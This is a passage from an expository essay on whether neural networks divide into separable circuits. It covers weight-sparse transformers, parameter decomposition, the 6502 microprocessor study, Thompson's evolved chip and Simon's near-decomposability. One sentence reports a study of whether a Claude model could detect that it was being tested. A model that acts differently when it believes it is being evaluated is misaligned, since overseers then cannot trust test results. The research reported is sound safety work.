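These are worst-case results, so they don't prove that finding circuits in trained networks is hopeless. Training might produce networks with enough structure to make the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also note that researchers can translate some versions of the problem into a form that existing software often solves well.

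Neural networks and electronics both pose computationally hard problems. Deciding whether a logic circuit can ever output a 1 is NP-complete, yet engineers still check large chips, partly because they designed them in blocks. Faster computers would not settle which circuit in a neural network is the right one. Méloux and colleagues searched small networks almost completely and found several circuits for the same behaviour.

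### Does talk of circuits promise too much?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, lists how to divide a network into parts as an open problem. Many leading researchers already accept that they do not know how to do this, so it would be unfair to say that the word "circuit" has fooled the field. But researchers are less careful in everyday practice. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers look for the subgraph "responsible" for a task, and that benchmarks score algorithms on whether they recover one correct circuit or the smallest one.

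Having several correct circuits might not be a problem if all of them are useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view and compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Different circuits for one behaviour, however, often lead to different predictions about interventions, so it matters which circuit a researcher has found and what it leaves out. Someone who believes that n₁ and n₂ are the whole XOR mechanism will expect removing n₃ to change nothing, but removing it halves the output for a = 1, b = 0.

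Philosophers of science have long debated how to divide a system into parts. Many hold that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, so the right parts depend on what someone wants to explain. A physiologist and a surgeon can divide the same body differently without either being wrong. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that interpretability researchers should draw on such work to clarify their concepts. This work could prevent some pointless disputes, such as whether neurons or heads are the true components regardless of the question. But it doesn't resolve the problem raised by Méloux and colleagues, who held both the behaviour and the standard of explanation fixed and still found thousands of incompatible answers.

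Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that trained networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. They say an explanation has to match the steps inside the network as well as its answers. This helps with the XOR example, where the explanation that best matches the steps is that the network uses both rules and adds the results. But a complete explanation of a large model could be faithful and still be too long for anyone to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field's success depends on the conjecture that there are explanations people can understand, which they call explanatory optimism.

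Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims for complete understanding. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team would instead work on specific safety problems and measure its progress on test tasks. In Nanda's example, a study of whether a Claude model could detect that it was being tested, adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. This approach doesn't depend on finding a circuit, whether or not a unique one exists.

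*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical reply, argues that the plan will displace research aimed at understanding. If interpretability has to beat simpler methods on every test, only the work that beats them will survive, whether or not it explains anything. A commenter on the team's own post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, added that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. These arguments give some researchers reason to keep trying to take networks apart, but they are not evidence that the attempt will succeed. The team's decision shouldn't be read as evidence of failure either, because the team was choosing where its effort would do the most good.

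Other proposals try to improve the parts. Network neuroscience treats the brain as a graph and looks for communities, which are groups of regions with more connections to each other than to the rest. Researchers could look for similar groups in a trained network without first deciding what each group does. But a language model's connections include large interference weights, so a densely connected group might not have a function. More broadly, Méloux and colleagues point to Vilas and colleagues, who draw on cognitive neuroscience to argue that researchers should trust an explanation only when it passes several different kinds of test. This should eliminate many bad circuits, but in the XOR example it would help only if the tests covered the size of the output as well as whether it is above 0.25.

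Li and Subramani ask whether the definition of a circuit should change instead. They propose a "soft" or "fuzzy" subgraph that varies across inputs, in place of one fixed set of parts. They also suggest that overlap between tasks may be a strength, because reusable parts may let a model handle new problems. A soft circuit would represent uncertain membership better, but a score for each part would not show which parts work together. If half the searches on the XOR network returned n₁ and n₂ and the other half returned n₃ and n₄, every neuron would score 0.5. The scores would be the same if the pairs had been n₁ with n₃ and n₂ with n₄, although neither of those pairs computes XOR.

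## Weight-sparse transformers and parameter decomposition: obtaining separable parts

A circuit board is easy to divide into parts because most pairs of components have no wire between them. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron has a nonzero weight to nearly every coordinate of the residual stream, so researchers looking for a circuit must decide which connections to ignore. A team at OpenAI tried to make circuits easier to find by training networks with very few connections. Another team, now mostly at Goodfire, leaves the network as it is and divides up its weights instead of its neurons.

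### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept during the first part of training, and the sparsest models ended with only about one nonzero weight in 1,000. Every weight still received updates, so a weight that had been set to zero could become nonzero again if an update made it large enough to keep.

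An ordinary residual stream has no preferred coordinates, but a sparse model's stream does, because rotating it would make most of the model's zero weights nonzero. The individual coordinates, which the team calls channels, can therefore work more like separate wires.

The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes the model needed to answer well. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a single read from or write to a residual channel. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. The algorithm froze every deleted node at its average value over the training data. It used the same selection for all prompts and token positions, so the resulting circuit, unlike an attribution graph, covers a whole task. At equal accuracy on the tasks, circuits in a sparse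 model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall.

### Closing a string

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
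2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value to the current position, where a positive value promotes a double mark and a negative value promotes a single one.

Suppose the attention score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens, and the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere. Softmax gives the opening mark a weight of 0.94, so the head outputs 0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single mark. With 99 other tokens the weight falls to 0.6, but the sign of the output still correctly distinguishes the two marks.

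The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. A researcher could inspect the other 32 by hand, but a neuron in an ordinary model has far too many edges for that.

In another task, the model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, which is above the threshold. Two among 20 tokens average 0.1, the same as one among ten, so the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the complete sparse model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the circuit than a high faithfulness score,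 because the circuit was used to predict a mistake on inputs outside the original task.

But this circuit is harder to separate from its surroundings. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The diagram also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges. The team had removed some components it judged redundant and rescaled other signals to compensate. In more complex tasks, concepts were still often spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

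*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, examines single weights across the whole training distribution instead of on one task. Its automated method generates a short explanation of when a weight matters and tests it on new data. The paper applies the method to Gao and colleagues' coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M, a small dense language model. According to the conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, 17 to 35% of nonzero weights in the sparse models had explanations that passed, compared with 5 to 9% in the dense ones. Sparse training clearly helped, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still lacked such an explanation.

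### Cost, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up those blocks. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, but the team has not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team thinks weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

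To learn about existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected them with bridges. Before each attention or MLP layer, a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards both accurate translation and good predictions when a computation begins in one model, crosses a bridge, and finishes in the other.

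The team tested the bridges on the quotation-mark task. One channel in the sparse model tracks the type of mark, and they shifted it from its value for a double mark towards its value for a single one. When they translated this change and applied it to the dense model, that model's probability of producing a single mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

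These tests show that a channel in the sparse model can correspond to a meaningful direction in the dense one, but not that the two models compute that signal in the same way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, raised the same concern about transcoders and compared it to sorting, where many algorithms give the same result. Bridges reduce this risk by making the models agree before every layer, but the two models could still use different methods within each layer.

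A pruned circuit may also fail to describe even the sparse model it came from. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match the model's "true computations". This can happen because the pruning procedure selects circuits for getting the task right, not for doing what the full model does. Gao and colleagues did find that removing a circuit's nodes badly damaged the full model's performance, which shows that those nodes matter, but other nodes could matter too. The team also acknowledges that its circuits fail a stricter test, in which deleted nodes take values from other inputs instead of their average values.

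### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition needs no second network. It starts from an existing dense model and writes the weights as a sum. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treated all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers, θ, and looked for components of the same length that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

There are infinitely many ways to do this, so the team trained the components to meet three conditions:

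1. Faithfulness: the components sum to the original weights. This is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, which concerns only behaviour.
2. Minimality: on any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
3. Simplicity: each component involves as few layers as possible, and its matrices have low rank. A matrix of rank one reads along a single direction and writes along a single direction.

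For each input, the parameter decomposition method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters. It then runs the network with the sum of the k highest-scoring components as its weights, and adjusts those components to bring the output closer to the original network's. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, for example, removing it should affect only inputs that use that fact, even if its weights involve neurons in many layers.

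Braun and colleagues tried this on the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has one column for each feature, so the natural components are five matrices, each with one of those columns and zeros elsewhere. The method found these almost exactly, although the columns were about 11% too short and training was "very brittle". Standard factorisations such as singular value decomposition could find at most two components, because the matrix has only two rows.

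Even a perfect decomposition can leave components whose effects depend on one another. In the pentagon worked out by hand earlier, the components' weights add up exactly to the full network's. If feature 1 alone is active, component 1 alone gives the same outputs as the full network. But if features 1 and 3 are both active, components 1 and 3 together output zero everywhere, while the full network outputs 0.309 for feature 2. Reproducing that false signal requires component 2, even though feature 2 is absent.

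The team also decomposed the 50-neuron network that applies ReLU to 100 inputs, the one whose interpretation Bhagat and colleagues later disputed. They found a component for each input, and these components shared many neurons. When they removed half of the components but kept those for the active inputs, the output usually changed little. However, some components also did part of the computation for a second input.

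### Testing combinations of removals

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) divided each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Instead of using gradient estimates and a fixed number k, they trained small networks to predict how important each piece is on the current input, as a number g from 0 to 1. They multiplied each piece by a random number between g and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while a piece with an importance of 0 may be removed completely, partly or not at all. Training keeps the output close to the original network's while pushing the importances down.

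The random numbers matter because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that always removed the unimportant pieces together could wrongly discard both. Random removals will sometimes remove only one, which changes the logit by 1, so both pieces count as important.

The new method recovered the five columns of the pentagon network at almost exactly the right length. It also worked on toy networks where the previous method had failed, including one that spread each computation over three layers.

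In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Random removals may miss the most damaging combinations, so the researchers added an adversary that searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changes the output most. They also added a penalty that encourages pieces to be important on fewer inputs.

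About 10,000 pieces remained in use across the model, with an average of 205 needed at each token position. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the discarded pieces carried some of its ability.

The pieces cut across attention heads. One head in the model attends mostly to the previous token, and other heads in the same layer do so to a lesser extent. The researchers traced much of this behaviour to one piece of the query matrix and one of the key matrix, each spread across several heads. Removing the pair's contribution to the attention scores eliminated the attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had shown it strongly or moderately.

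### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces of the model that produce this prediction, first with the adversary and then without it.

| | Search without the adversary | Search with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces in the circuit | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her", circuit only | 0.895 | 1.000 |
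| Probability of "her", adversary controls the other pieces | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two short, easily understood chains. One carries the information that a princess is female forward to the word "lost". The other responds to the verb and promotes a pronoun. With only these pieces, the model assigns a higher probability to "her" than the full model does. But the six exclude the pieces that suppress other words, so the prediction collapses when the adversary restores the wrong combination of the remaining pieces.

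This is also a problem for the pruned circuits in sparse transformers, because Gao and colleagues froze the deleted nodes at their averages and did not look for a worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the existing work on finding circuits has this weakness. Checking that a circuit's parts are necessary would not reveal this weakness. Removing one of the six pieces from the full model changed its top prediction to "his", even though the six were far from a complete account.

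An adversary can also be too strict, because it can combine many tiny effects that would never normally occur together. The team's own decomposition holds up only against a short search. The adversary had changed the model's predictions by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 40.2 after 320, measured by KL divergence. The researchers don't know how much robustness a good decomposition needs, so they can't say exactly how many pieces belong in the circuit for "her".

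### Separate parts and terms of a sum

Two parts of a sparse transformer are separate in the same way as two parts of a circuit board, because there is no direct connection between them. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. These components share neurons and even individual weights, so they are separate only as terms in that sum.

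Writing a network's parameters as a sum of terms is like describing a resistor that passes 3 amperes per volt as two resistors in parallel, one passing 2 amperes per volt and the other 1. Two resistors passing 1.5 each would give the same total current, and no measurement of the original resistor could favour either description. Researchers using parameter decomposition choose between such descriptions by testing which terms the network can do without on which inputs. The choice therefore has an experimental basis, but it also depends on the tests and penalties they use.

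A term of a sum can still be useful on its own. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that was active mainly on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the direction it writes to so that the model would complete emoticons with "o" for a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better, with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on only ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the edit did, but disturbed text in general more. The team chose this task because a few pieces seemed to handle only that, so most other edits would probably be harder.

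### How much the objective determines the parts

The two 2025 methods gave different results for the network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons. The earlier one divided the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs into about 100 components, one for each input. The later one produced a single rank-50 component that is needed on every input. The researchers had not been sure beforehand which answer was right. Bushnaq and colleagues trust the later result and attribute the earlier one to a poor choice of k.

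But the later method also split the matrix into roughly one piece per input when the penalty on importance was higher. The reconstruction became worse at that setting, which is a good reason to reject it. Nobody knows the right decomposition of a language model in advance, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs like this.

One encouraging sign is that when Bushnaq and colleagues allowed their language-model decomposition between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the features available to them. So the number of pieces in use doesn't simply reflect how many are allowed, though it could still depend on the penalties or the choice of rank-one pieces.

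Rank-one pieces may not always be simple enough, because some seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or strongly negative. The researchers say they have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. They also have not yet explained how the pieces interact when their signals meet at a neuron's activation function. Their diagrams summarise these interactions with gradients, which are valid only for the prompt they were measured on.

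## A microprocessor and an evolved chip: electrical circuits that resist analysis

Engineers can analyze most electronics part by part because other engineers built them from parts they understood. It is unclear whether electrical circuits are easy to analyze in general, or only when someone designed them to be. Two experiments address this question. In one, researchers studied a well-understood chip as if they knew nothing about its design. In the other, an automatic search configured a chip without a design to follow.

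### A processor running Donkey Kong

The MOS 6502 is a 1970s processor that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and wrote a simulator that tracks the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, started the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip and analysed its activity with methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

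Engineers know how this processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A successful method should recover at least some of this hierarchy.

Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still got far enough to draw its first frame.

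| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to describe any of the 186 as a "Donkey Kong transistor", because transistors implement simple functions such as addition, which any program can use. Suppose that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong subtracts before its first frame. Disabling a transistor needed only for subtraction would stop Donkey Kong and neither of the other games, but it would also stop a payroll program that subtracts. Donkey Kong itself is stored in the game's memory, not in the processor.

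Unlike a microprocessor's transistors, a trained network's weights contain what it has learned, so a neuron for Texas is not absurd in the way a transistor for Donkey Kong is. But researchers can still make the same mistake. In Li and Subramani's tests, for example, removing certain neurons mostly damaged one task, yet those neurons might do a general job that none of the other five tasks needed.

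The 1,565 transistors whose loss had no effect were not necessarily idle either. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by forcing it on, so one that was already on throughout the test would seem unimportant even if the game depended on it. Others might have had substitutes, just as the name mover heads in GPT-2 have backup heads.

### Brightness, rhythms and clock signals

The other methods also found patterns but explained little. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. Jonas and Kording knew that the ones they examined had no direct role in setting brightness, though similar cells in a brain might be mistaken for brightness detectors. The link probably arose because brightness and the processor's activity both change between stages of a game. Labelling a network's neurons by the inputs that activate them could lead to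 the same mistake.

Average activity across regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. The team also used Granger causality, a test of whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. With this test, they correctly inferred that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall they missed the influence in the opposite direction.

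The method most like a sparse autoencoder was non-negative matrix factorisation, which described the activity of all the transistors as weighted sums of six underlying signals. Two of these closely followed opposite phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real variables in the processor, but Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the six signals with 25 they already knew about. Finding a clock signal also did little to explain how the processor adds two numbers.

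### What network researchers can do better

Researchers can read every weight in a neural network, but neuroscientists cannot do the same with a brain. Jonas and Kording had the equivalent for the processor, a complete list of connections, which the simulator depended on. To interpret the wiring directly, they used a clustering algorithm designed for maps of brain cells. In the part of the chip around three registers, it sorted the transistors into several types, though physically they are all of one type. Some of these groupings made sense, such as one that stores values from one moment to the next, but the algorithm did not find the processor's hierarchy.

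An electrical engineer could get further with the same list by looking for standard gates. Elhage and colleagues similarly checked a small transformer's weights for the induction mechanism they had in mind. Full access to the wiring is much more useful to someone who has an idea of what to look for. Jonas and Kording agree that they could have searched for an adder if they had known about adders in advance.

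Jonas and Kording also think the removals would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which code the processor was running. Language-model researchers can come close to this with template sentences like those Wang and colleagues used. They can also measure how far the logits move, whereas Jonas and Kording recorded only whether a game started.

The study is a warning about methods. It doesn't show that the processor resists analysis, since electrical engineering students learn to analyze it. The warning also applies to network research. If a method cannot find the adders in a chip that has them, its failure to find clearly separate parts in a network is weak evidence that there are none. The patterns it does find could be as superficial as the chip's rhythms.

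### Evolving a circuit

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) provides stronger evidence that electrical circuits themselves can be hard to analyse. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. Each cell can perform a simple logic function and exchange signals with its four neighbours. The experiment used a 10-by-10 block of cells in one corner of the chip, with one input, one output and 1,800 bits of settings.

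The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, because the circuit could time the waves, but Thompson didn't provide one, and many people thought the task was impossible. A cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

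Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

1. Generate 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the real chip, play five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and score the string by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
3. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation. Make the other 49 by recombining and slightly altering earlier strings, with a preference for those that scored well.
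4. Return to step 2 with the new strings.

The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts whatever its input. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

The score depended only on the circuit's output, so nothing rewarded an orderly layout. The final circuit had many feedback loops and no clear modules, which Thompson found unsurprising.

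### Cells with no wire to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed randomly chosen cells at 0 or 1 and kept each change that didn't harm performance. This method closely resembles the searches that remove parts of a neural network until only a circuit is left. It ran into a familiar problem, because fixing certain cells one at a time had effects too small for the automatic test to detect, while fixing them all together had a noticeable effect. Thompson had to intervene and watch the output on an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

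In the end, 32 cells were left. Some had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them. Holding one such cell's output constant severely disrupted the circuit, although that output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The cells weren't working as ordinary logic gates either. A gate is a strong amplifier, and digital designers follow rules that give its output time to settle at 0 or 1. The search had no such rules, so it could use any behaviour of the transistors, including voltages that were still changing.

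A circuit diagram assumes that separate components affect each other only through wires. That assumption failed in the evolved chip, which was ordinary silicon. An engineer could try to add each stray influence to the diagram as an extra component, but would have to discover those influences first. Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced its behaviour.

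The circuit also depended on its temperature and on the particular silicon it ran on. It had evolved at about 31°C and worked perfectly within 5 degrees of that. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C, the output was no longer steady for the higher tone, and at 23.5°C it was no longer steady for the lower one. Moving the best circuit to another region of the same chip reduced its score by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population was nearly perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Performance also dropped on a second chip of the same model.

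A neural network has no hidden connections like these. A neuron receives input only through its weights, because engineers designed the computer that runs the network to prevent any other influence. In this respect, a network is more like a set of components joined by wires than Thompson's chip is. The network and the chip have similar origins, since an automatic process adjusted the settings of each to improve a score.

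### Why designed parts come apart

Designing Thompson's circuit on paper would have meant solving equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon at once. Because nobody can do that, Thompson explains, engineers break a system into parts they can understand, restrict how those parts interact, and then do the same at higher levels. One such restriction is a clock, which gives the gates' outputs time to settle before other gates use them, so an engineer can ignore the voltages in between.

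On this argument, a circuit has separable parts because its designer needed to understand it, not because it is electrical. The 6502 and the evolved chip obey the same physics, but only the 6502 divides into adders and registers. Thompson thought a human designer working under the restrictions would need significantly more silicon for the same task. Similarly, Gao and colleagues needed far more computation to train transformers with few connections.

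But one circuit with 100 cells and a single task is weak evidence about undesigned systems in general. Living things have no designer either, yet they have organs made of tissues, which are made of cells.

### Simon's two watchmakers

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explained how this could happen without a designer. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning and interrupting them. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora first builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins ten groups into a larger one, and finally joins ten of those into a watch. When Hora is interrupted, he loses only the group he is working on.

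Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Hora finishes a group of ten without interruption with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Tempus finishes a 1,000-part watch without interruption with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Simon estimated that Tempus would take 4,000 times as long as Hora per watch, but he left out most of the time Hora spends on groups that succeed. Including it lowers the figure to about 2,000.

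Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much faster when their parts are stable on their own, so most complex systems in nature should be built this way. *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (Simon, 2002) makes a related argument about organisms that evolve by mutation and natural selection.

Systems like this tend to be nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each part are strong and those between parts are weak but not negligible. Simon's example is a building with good insulation between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside them. Suppose four cubicles stand in a row, two to a room, at 30, 10, 20 and 0 degrees. The wall between the rooms conducts heat a hundredth as well as the partitions. If the difference within a room halves every 20 minutes, then after two hours the rooms have settled at about 20 and 10 degrees, almost independently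 of each other. The difference between the rooms takes about 67 hours to halve. During that time, one thermometer in each room gives the approximate temperature of both its cubicles.

The equations for this building also describe a circuit of resistors and capacitors, so an electrical circuit can be nearly decomposable just because some of its connections are much weaker than others. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, showed how to treat such a system as a superposition of independent subsystems and one overall system with a single variable for each subsystem.

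This result is harder to apply to a neural network because it concerns systems that change over time and that a matrix can describe. A transformer is nonlinear, and it computes each token in a single pass, so there is no long period in which only the averages matter. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's essay, the philosopher Paul Cilliers objected more broadly that connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict. He thought it "a little optimistic" to assume that they matter less.

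Simon also admitted that complex systems without a hierarchy might "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". This is a concern for interpretability, where the circuits that researchers have described most fully may be unusually separable because separable circuits are the ones their methods can find.

### When a whole is the sum of its parts

Parts can be separable without simply adding up. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, sets out four conditions that a property of a system must meet to be a mere sum of its parts' properties:

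1. It stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones.
2. Adding or removing parts changes its amount but not its kind.
3. It stays the same when someone splits the system up and regroups the parts.
4. The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing it.

Mass meets all four, but very few other properties do. Wimsatt's example of an apparent sum is a chain of amplifiers. If one doubles a signal and another triples it, the chain multiplies the signal by six in either order. This counts as a sum because the logarithms add. But real amplifiers have a maximum output. Suppose the doubling amplifier cannot output more than 5 volts, and the input is 1 volt. Doubling first gives 2 volts and then 6. Tripling first gives 3 volts and then 5 instead of 6, so the order matters.

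A transformer's final residual stream passes a similar test only under special conditions. Once researchers have recorded each layer's output, they can add those outputs in any order or grouping. But rearranging the layers themselves would change each layer's input and therefore its output. Wimsatt warns that researchers often exaggerate how far a system is a sum of its parts because they hold some things constant, find that the parts add, and later forget what they held constant.

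Ordinary electronics fails the conditions too. A capacitor, an inductor and a resistor can form an oscillator when connected correctly to a voltage source, but none of them oscillates alone. Wimsatt therefore uses a distinction from the biologist Richard Levins. In an aggregate system, the arrangement of the parts doesn't matter. In a composed system, such as "an engineer's circuit", the arrangement matters, but we can learn a part's properties by studying it in isolation. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together, and it may not be clear what they are.

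Neural networks share features with both composed and evolved systems. Researchers can describe a single neuron completely in isolation, like a component in an engineer's circuit. But as Méloux and colleagues showed, it may not be clear how to group neurons into larger parts.

### Which side gradient descent is on

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights at once to reduce it. Tempus's problem doesn't arise here, because the weights keep their values when training stops. It didn't arise in Thompson's search either, because the search always kept its best circuit.

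Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 are enough, because each dial can be set without regard to the others. A gradient also provides information about every dial, but that information depends on the current positions of all the others. Gradient descent can therefore make progress even when the dials interact strongly, so it relies less on independent parts than a blind search does. Ordinary training also resembles Thompson's search in that both reward only the output.

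These are reasons to expect trained networks to be less separable than organisms. Jonas and Kording suggest that if the brain uses anything like gradient descent, the difficulty of understanding deep networks may mean that the brain is hard to understand too.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, Wimsatt argues that evolution depends on traits being able to change fairly independently. If every change to a bird's beak also altered its heart, few changes to the beak would be improvements. A weaker version of this argument applies to gradient descent, because each weight's slope is calculated with the other weights held fixed. Suppose a network outputs a × b, both weights are 1, and the target is 2. Each slope is 1, so raising both weights by 0.5 should bring the output from 1 to 2. The output actually rises to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which overshoots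 the target. Strong interactions therefore require smaller training steps, which may give weakly interacting parts a slight advantage.

Training may also favour parts that are useful in many situations, since many examples will push the weights of those parts in the same direction. Induction heads, for example, have appeared in several separately trained models. Thompson planned to seek a similar effect in hardware by scoring each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures. He hoped evolution would then favour circuits that did not depend on the peculiarities of one chip.

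But a part can be reusable without being separable. An adder in the 6502 serves many programs, and an engineer can still study it alone because its designers gave it a few well-defined inputs and outputs. Training also reused neurons in the toy network that computed absolute values, but this caused interference that other neurons had to correct. Ordinary training can reward reuse, but it does not directly favor connections that are few or clean.
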